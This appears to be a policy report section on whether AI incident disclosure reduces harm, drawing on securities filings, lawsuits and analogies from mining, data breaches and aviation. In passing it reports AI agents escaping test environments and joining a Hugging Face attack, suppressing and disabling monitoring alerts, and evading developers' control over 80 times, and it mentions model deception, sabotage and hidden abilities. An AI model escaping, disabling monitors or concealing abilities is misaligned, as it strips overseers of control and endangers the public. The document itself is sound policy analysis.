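Publication could reduce harm in four main ways, and each should leave signs that researchers can look for.

| How it could help | What would support it | What would undercut it |
|---|---|---|
| Other companies learn from a report | They find and fix the same fault soon afterwards | They repeat the mistake, or had already fixed it |
| Customers and investors choose better | Buyers switch suppliers, limit what agents may do or demand new contract terms | Open and secretive companies get the same sales, terms and share prices |
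| Regulators act | They use published facts to open inquiries, and companies then change their practices | They read the reports and do nothing, or would have acted anyway |
| The company improves because others will read the document | Its incidents fall compared with those of similar companies that don't publish | It rewrites the document but works as before |

Hoefer also expects that incident reports would show evaluators what real behaviour to test for and help insurers work out which controls reduce risk.

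Testing whether publishing these documents makes AI safer requires a count of incidents that doesn't depend on what companies choose to report. Suppose AI agents cause 100 break-ins one year, and companies report 10 of them. A new reporting law then takes effect, and the next year agents cause 60 break-ins and companies report 30. Reports have tripled even though break-ins have fallen by 40%.

### What investors can find out

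US securities filings are a useful source of evidence because listed companies must file them regularly and can face legal liability for misleading statements. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) compared these filings with the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports. Of 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026, they could match 307 to 21 US-listed companies that had developed or used the AI system involved. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

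| Most specific disclosure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. Most of the few incidents that companies did disclose had cost them money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow, for example, reported charges of about $304 million for closing its business of buying and selling homes with an algorithm. Companies disclosed none of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, and none of the 57 errors by generative AI.

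The study doesn't show that the companies broke the law, since they only have to disclose what would matter to a reasonable investor. It excludes unlisted developers such as OpenAI. Four companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft) account for 238 of the 307 incidents. If a company described an incident only on its website, the study counts that incident as missing.

Chincholikar and Chawla checked their search by reading all the relevant filings for 40 incidents in the bottom two rows. They found no missed disclosures and put the upper bound on the miss rate at 7.2%. But only 20 of those incidents came from the group of 278, so for that group the check can only rule out a miss rate above about 14%. At that rate, the search would have missed about 39 disclosures. Even then, around 85% of the incidents would have had no specific disclosure, so the main finding holds up well.

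In the preprint *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) examined whether filings had warned of the right kind of risk, even if they never mentioned the incident. AI models labelled the 1,901 incidents, and humans checked samples. Companies had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in about 45% of cases, and disclosed it neither before nor after in 50%. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The researchers think this is because filings mostly record harms that could cost the company money. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the individual incidents, which is close to the smaller study's result.

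Companies have become better at naming types of risk in their filings. The share of incidents involving a type of risk the company had never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), which analyses more than 30,000 filings, found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though many of the mentions were generic. But companies rarely added to their warnings after something went wrong. When an incident matched a risk the company had already disclosed, 45% of the relevant passages stayed the same in the next filing, and another 44% changed without adding anything about that type of risk.

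Allmendinger and colleagues also give three examples of companies that fixed a problem. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars after an accident in October 2023, Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million settlement, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. In each case the company was responding to regulators, courts or the press, not to its own disclosure.

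### Using a company's own words against it

When a company publishes its safety framework, outsiders can compare it with what the company does. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tried this in February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity. The company's Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards at that level against models that deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

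OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when high cyber risk coincided with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the report released with the model. It also said the model hadn't shown this autonomy in proxy tests, which it used because it had no definitive test. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

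The complaint led to no announced decision at the time. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation, so outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone with the power to decide was looking at the complaint. Publishing the framework was informative because it gave critics specific commitments they could accuse OpenAI of breaking. But there is no evidence in this episode that OpenAI added a safeguard because of the complaint. A framework doesn't restrain a company much if the company can interpret an ambiguity in its own favour on release day.

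Authorities reacted more strongly to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. In a letter dated 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other state attorneys general complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its isolated test environment was actually isolated. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* puts the coalition at 15 states. It also says OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, although OpenAI had run it only internally, so some readers in government misunderstood a basic fact.

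California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental tests were under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

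Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the suit cites OpenAI's October disclosure that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as well as a later OpenAI research report which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI also told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and they are not confirmed cyberattacks.

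Published accounts can also help the defendant. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but according to OpenAI's August account, its own staff made the connection and contacted Hugging Face.

The state wants court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court treated each of the 80 cases as one violation by both named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, though the state may count differently. The court orders could matter much more than the penalties. OpenAI's spokesman said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published.

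Four days earlier, several advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the same unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws on press reports of the year's incidents, such as the entry into an Australian government database and the false police tip in Philadelphia. The groups allege that, after the Hugging Face attack, several companies were reportedly investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of similar events. If so, one company's disclosure may have prompted others to check their own systems, consistent with the prediction in the first row of the table. Fear of regulators could also explain the investigations.

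So publication has helped authorities and plaintiffs act. It is too early to know whether their cases will change how companies test agents.

### Where disclosure reduced harm

An older AI case gives some reason to think that publishing can help. In 2018 researchers published the error rates of three companies' software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. It did much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. When Raji and Buolamwini retested the software for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for this group. The comparison is imperfect because nobody had tested those two earlier. More accurate software also doesn't always mean less harm, since it may make surveillance easier.

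In this case, outsiders ran a test they could repeat on every company's product and published the results. Today's system cards also contain test results, but the developer usually picks the tests, and outsiders often can't rerun them.

Mining gives better evidence on whether companies improve because others will read about them. After 2010, US law required listed companies to include their mines' safety records in financial reports. The records were already public on a regulator's website, so the law mainly brought them to a new audience. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared mines owned by listed companies with other mines and found that safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the mines covered by the law, while labour productivity fell by about 0.9%.

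The researchers think greater awareness of safety was a likely cause, since the law revealed little new information. A similar effect seems possible in AI, because a chief executive who has to sign off on a list of incidents may ask more questions about them. But federal inspectors issue the mine citations, and mine owners must report injuries under common rules. AI companies mostly describe themselves in their own terms, so a chief executive could ask for a more favorable description instead of looking into the incidents.

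### Letters after a data breach

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimates that state laws requiring companies to notify people when their personal data is lost or stolen reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. The study used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. Because states adopted the laws in different years, it compared states with and without them, controlling for lasting differences between states and for national trends.

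By the study's figures, breaches caused up to 35% of known identity thefts, so the law reduced all identity theft by about 2% at most. The estimate is uncertain partly because a notification letter may prompt more victims to complain, which would make the law look less effective than it was. Still, it is a direct estimate of harm, which AI research lacks.

People who receive a data breach letter can protect themselves by freezing their credit or changing a password. A firm can likewise change a password that an AI agent has stolen, but only if it is notified, and the state AI laws don't require developers to notify it. A system card is much less useful for this, because it describes a model before anyone knows whom it will harm.

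Few people seem to leave a company after it notifies them of a data breach. In a 2016 RAND survey of American adults, 11% of those who had received a breach letter stopped dealing with the company, while 62% accepted an offer of free credit monitoring. A hospital that depends on a supplier's software may find it even harder to leave.

AI laws will also be harder to study. California, New York and Illinois all regulate the same few developers, so hardly any comparable companies fall outside the laws. The best comparison may be between developers just above and just below California's $500 million revenue threshold, but there will be few of them.

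### Securities rules on cyberattacks

Disclosure rules for cyberattacks are probably the closest match to the AI laws, and the evidence on them is mixed. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research which found that companies whose filings warned of cyber risks were more likely to suffer breaches later, so the warnings gave investors useful information. The link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include such warnings whatever their exposure. AI frameworks face the same danger, since they could all end up with the same ten headings and similar paragraphs.

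The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed the first year of filings under the SEC's four-day rule for material cyber incidents. It found a 60% rise in disclosed incidents, but fewer than one in ten disclosures described the material impact. Some companies used the new category for incidents they hadn't judged material, and in May 2024 an SEC official asked them to use a different one to avoid confusing investors. The increase in reports therefore doesn't necessarily mean better information, and it doesn't show whether attacks became rarer.

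In November 2023, before the SEC's disclosure rules took effect, a ransomware gang called AlphV complained to the agency that MeridianLink, a software company it claimed to have hacked, hadn't disclosed the attack. An extortionist could use an AI reporting law in the same way.

Like these rules, the AI laws set a high threshold for reporting and allow a lot of freedom over the wording. But Chincholikar and Chawla point out that cyber incidents tend to have clearer boundaries than AI harms, which are often diffuse, with responsibility split between a developer, a deployer and a platform. A company can usually count stolen records, but counting the people a chatbot misled is much harder.

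Investors do sometimes react. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) found that share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when the public discovered an attack that a company had withheld, compared with about 0.7% for attacks that companies disclosed, partly because companies tended to withhold the more serious attacks. For AI, Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that share prices fall less after an incident if the company had already disclosed the risk, perhaps because investors had priced it in or had stopped paying attention to it.

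### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report unsafe events to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator, the FAA, generally doesn't fine or suspend someone who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

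This is good evidence that the system is informative. Its effect on accidents is harder to establish, because every US airline got the system at once and flying became safer for other reasons too. After the 1974 crash, for example, the FAA required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Reporting to NASA is also voluntary, so the number of reports on a problem doesn't show how common it is.

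AI developers run similar agents on similar tests, so one company could easily learn from another's near miss, and the federal agencies' October 2026 practices invite voluntary reports. NIST isn't a regulator, so it could collect these reports as NASA does in aviation. But it can't promise that California's Attorney General will forgo a penalty, so some researchers want safe harbours. Pilots also report their own mistakes, but an engineer who does so to an AI agency may be revealing the employer's secrets.

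### The objections, and what can be said in reply

Evidence from securities filings supports the complaint that disclosure produces boilerplate. The SolarWinds ruling suggested that vague statements are also legally safer. The best reply is to ask for specific facts, such as dates, numbers of runs and the status of each fix. That won't stop a company from choosing flattering numbers, but it makes companies' answers easier to compare.

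A related complaint is that lawyers write the documents for judges instead of customers. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex partly supports this, because it was about whether two conditions applied separately or together. Lawyers still have a legitimate role, since a careful definition could have prevented that dispute. Developers can keep the legal text precise and put a plain summary next to it, with a worked example of when each safeguard applies.

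The more serious worry, which the SolarWinds case also raised, is that publication discourages candid internal records. This would be very hard to measure because researchers can't count notes that engineers didn't write.

Aviation deals with this problem by separating learning from blame. NASA's system is confidential, and US law bars the use of the national accident investigators' reports as evidence in civil suits for damages, much like the narrow safe harbour described earlier. A similar rule for AI wouldn't remove the worry completely, because courts could still obtain an engineer's original emails.

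Documents can also give false reassurance. A hospital manager may see a 200-page system card, assume that someone competent has checked it, and spend less on the hospital's own tests. If the hospital's agent then reaches more patient data than the developer ever tested, the document has made the hospital less safe. Stating prominently what the tests didn't cover would help, but some busy managers will read only the conclusion. Public bodies could also require deployers to run their own tests, whatever their suppliers have published.

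Finally, disclosure costs money, which is hardest on small firms. If a report takes 500 staff hours to prepare, it would occupy one employee of a ten-person company for about three months, while a company of 5,000 would hardly notice. Big developers might welcome rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The state laws largely address this objection by reserving the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller deployers have less protection if large customers start demanding the same paperwork from everyone, so a short standard form like the clinic's one-page statement would help them.
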